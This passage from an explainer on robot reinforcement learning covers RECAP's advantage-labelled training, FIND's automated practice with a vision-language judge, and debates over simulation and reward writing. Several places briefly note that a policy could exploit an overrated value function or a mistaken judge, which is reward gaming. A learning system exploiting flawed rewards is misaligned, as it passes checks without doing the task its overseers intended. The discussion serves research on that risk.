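During practice, N is 50, which is about one second. Suppose V is −1,000, meaning the robot should finish in 1,000 steps. If V has risen to −930 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 930 + 1,000 = 20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot instead drops something and V falls to −1,200, the advantage is −250.

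This is close to the reward that Ghasemipour and colleagues obtained by predicting the number of steps left. Summing their reward over 50 steps and subtracting 50 gives the same result. But they trained their model only on demonstrations and then froze it, while RECAP also trains its value function on the robot's failures and retrains it after every round of practice.

### Telling the policy which actions were good

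RECAP trains the policy to imitate all the recorded actions, including the bad ones, but labels each action in the prompt. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the words "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". With the usual threshold, about 40% of the practice data counts as positive. When the trained robot performs a task, the prompt always contains "Advantage: positive".

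A made-up example shows the effect. To make espresso, the robot has to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, and lock it into the machine. Suppose it grips the handle straight in 30% of recorded attempts and at an angle in 70%. An angled grip often causes trouble later, so only 20% of angled grips get a positive label, compared with 80% of straight ones. Among the positive examples, the share of straight grips is

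0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

so the policy grips straight about twice as often as before. The team can strengthen the effect with an exponent β:

new policy ∝ π(a) · [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β

With β = 1, the share is 63%, and with β = 2 it is 87%. Amin and colleagues normally use 1 because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive, but they go up to 2.5 where it helps.

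RECAP makes an action more common if it gets a positive label more often than the average action. The drawer experiment followed almost the same rule, so RECAP could also reinforce a wrong action that the value function overrates. Unlike in the drawer experiment, though, people label the outcomes of the next round of attempts. If the policy starts to fail in a way the value function had rated highly, the new labels should lower that rating.

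### What practice added

Amin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of each task, then let it practise. Some of the attempts included corrections by a person who took over the robot's arms:

| Task | What counts as success | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Robot time, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | item folded and stacked in the correct corner within 200 seconds | 600 | 0 | 33 hours |
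| Fold 11 kinds of laundry | item folded correctly and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | 102 hours |
| Make a double espresso | all steps done within 200 seconds, with nothing dropped or spilled | 414 | 429 | 47 hours |
| Assemble cardboard boxes | box assembled and stacked within 600 seconds | 1,200 | 720 | 320 hours |

The last column assumes every attempt used its full time limit, so the real figures are probably lower. Several robots also worked in parallel.

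The main measure is throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, which rises when the robot becomes faster or more reliable. Practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and the varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For boxes, throughput fell after the first round of practice but had doubled by the end of the second. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, where the team tested button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

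Most of these gains combine the effects of rewards and corrections, but nobody corrected the robot in the T-shirt task. Throughput there still rose by 50% over two rounds, so learning from outcomes helped by itself. Two other algorithms that used the same data and value function did much worse than RECAP, which suggests that labelling the actions in the prompt also mattered.

### What people still do

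The reward formula is the same for every task, but people had to define success for each one by deciding how fast the robot must be, where the shirt should go and which mistakes ruin an espresso. Raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, which the team combined into one success label. For the boxes, raters judged nearly 2,000 attempts.

These judgments can also convey parts of the goal that the instruction leaves out. In one experiment, the instruction was "Fold the T-shirt", but a shirt counted as folded only if the collar was centred and facing up. The team laid the shirt out in a way that often led the policy to fold it with the collar down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute the result to reinforcement learning alone, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment,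 so the corrections may also have helped.

A more detailed instruction might have taken less work than labeling, but only if the policy could already connect the words "collar facing up" to the right movements. Labels work even if it can't, as long as it sometimes gets the fold right by chance.

People also have to correct large mistakes and reset the scene. RECAP marks every expert correction as positive, on the assumption that these corrections are always good. HIL-SERL doesn't need this assumption because it also learns from outcomes.

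### Choosing what to practise: FIND

Reward models such as RoboReward and Robometer could supply the success labels, but somebody would still have to put the objects back after each attempt. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND, a system that automates the labels and avoids most of the resets. A general vision-language model picks a task that is possible in the current scene. If the cube is already in the bowl, for example, the robot can practise taking it out.

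The eight tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. FIND favours the tasks on which the robot does worst. If p is the success rate over a task's last 20 attempts, its weight is

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where the small constant ε keeps mastered tasks in the rotation. If three tasks are possible and their success rates are 90%, 60% and 50%, their weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which are also the probabilities of choosing them.

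After each attempt, the model compares images from before and after to decide whether the task succeeded, and that result is the reward. The robot's main policy, π0.5, is fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task and then frozen. A small second network learns to adjust π0.5's actions, and the robot uses an adjustment only if it is expected to bring a clear improvement.

Fang and colleagues tested five general models as judges on 100 pairs of images, and the models were right 95% to 100% of the time. The team chose GPT-5.6 Terra, which made no mistakes. Over five training runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people in 800 final trials. GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings during practice put the rate at 70.4%, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned behavior that the model wrongly rates as success.

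The attempts were fairly easy to judge, though. The table held one drawer, one bowl and one mug, so the judge rarely had to tell similar objects apart, which is where Robometer failed. And because most attempts succeeded, even if the judge had accepted 3% of failures, only about 2% of the attempts it accepted at the start would have been failures.

In a typical run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and a person had to step in 30 times, mostly because an object had landed in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. So someone still has to stay near the robot, but doesn't have to watch and label every attempt.

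People also wrote the list of tasks and specified which ones are possible in which scenes. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not extend to tasks that don't leave behind a useful starting point for another task. For example, a robot can't turn espresso back into coffee beans the way it can take a cube back out of a bowl.

### Practising in simulation instead

Kyle Vedder, one of the researchers behind π0.7, doubts that practice under human supervision can cover enough tasks. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), Vedder argued that robots will develop as language models did. Language models first learned to imitate large amounts of text, and became much more reliable once they also practised on mathematics and programming problems and received a score for their answers. Robot models trained by imitation are also unreliable, and Vedder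 considers it untenable for people to correct them on every new task.

He is therefore confident that robots will learn mainly by imitation first, then by reinforcement learning in simulation. Developers would copy real scenes into a conventional simulator, train the policy there and return it to the real robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes such a system, which turns one physical task into many simulated variations. Practice in simulation needs no physical resets and causes no wear on the robot.

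Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, agrees that the main obstacle is the resources needed to obtain rewards by acting in the real world, but would use learned world models to avoid it. The best evidence for Vedder's route comes from walking. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, cites a humanoid from the company Figure that learned to walk in simulation and then walked in the real world without changes, but adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks.

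Training a VLA with rewards in simulation can raise its scores there. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, 2026) reports 99% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. LIBERO comes with programs that check whether each task is done, but for a new household task, somebody has to provide that check.

### Who would write the rewards?

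Language models had an advantage in mathematics because a program can often check an answer against the correct one. In a simulator, a program can also check whether a mug is on a coaster, but it can't as easily check whether a shirt is neatly folded. Princeton's IROM Lab says that reward for contact-heavy tasks "resists hand-design", and hopes to train world models that predict the reward as well as the next images.

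RECAP's formula would work in a simulator without changes, but it needs a success label for every attempt. People could label 600 folded shirts, but not the millions of attempts that make simulation attractive, so a program or a learned model would have to label those.

Coding agents could write the program, as GPT-4 did in Eureka. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses a recent project in which agents built the simulated scenes and wrote the rewards, without demonstrations. O'Shei warns that somebody still has to test the resulting policy on a real robot.

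Vedder's objection to human corrections also applies to rewards. If people can't correct a robot on every new task, they can't write and check a success test for every new task either. Agents or learned judges would have to do most of this work, and a policy that practises for millions of attempts has far more chances to find their mistakes than one that folds 600 shirts in front of a person.
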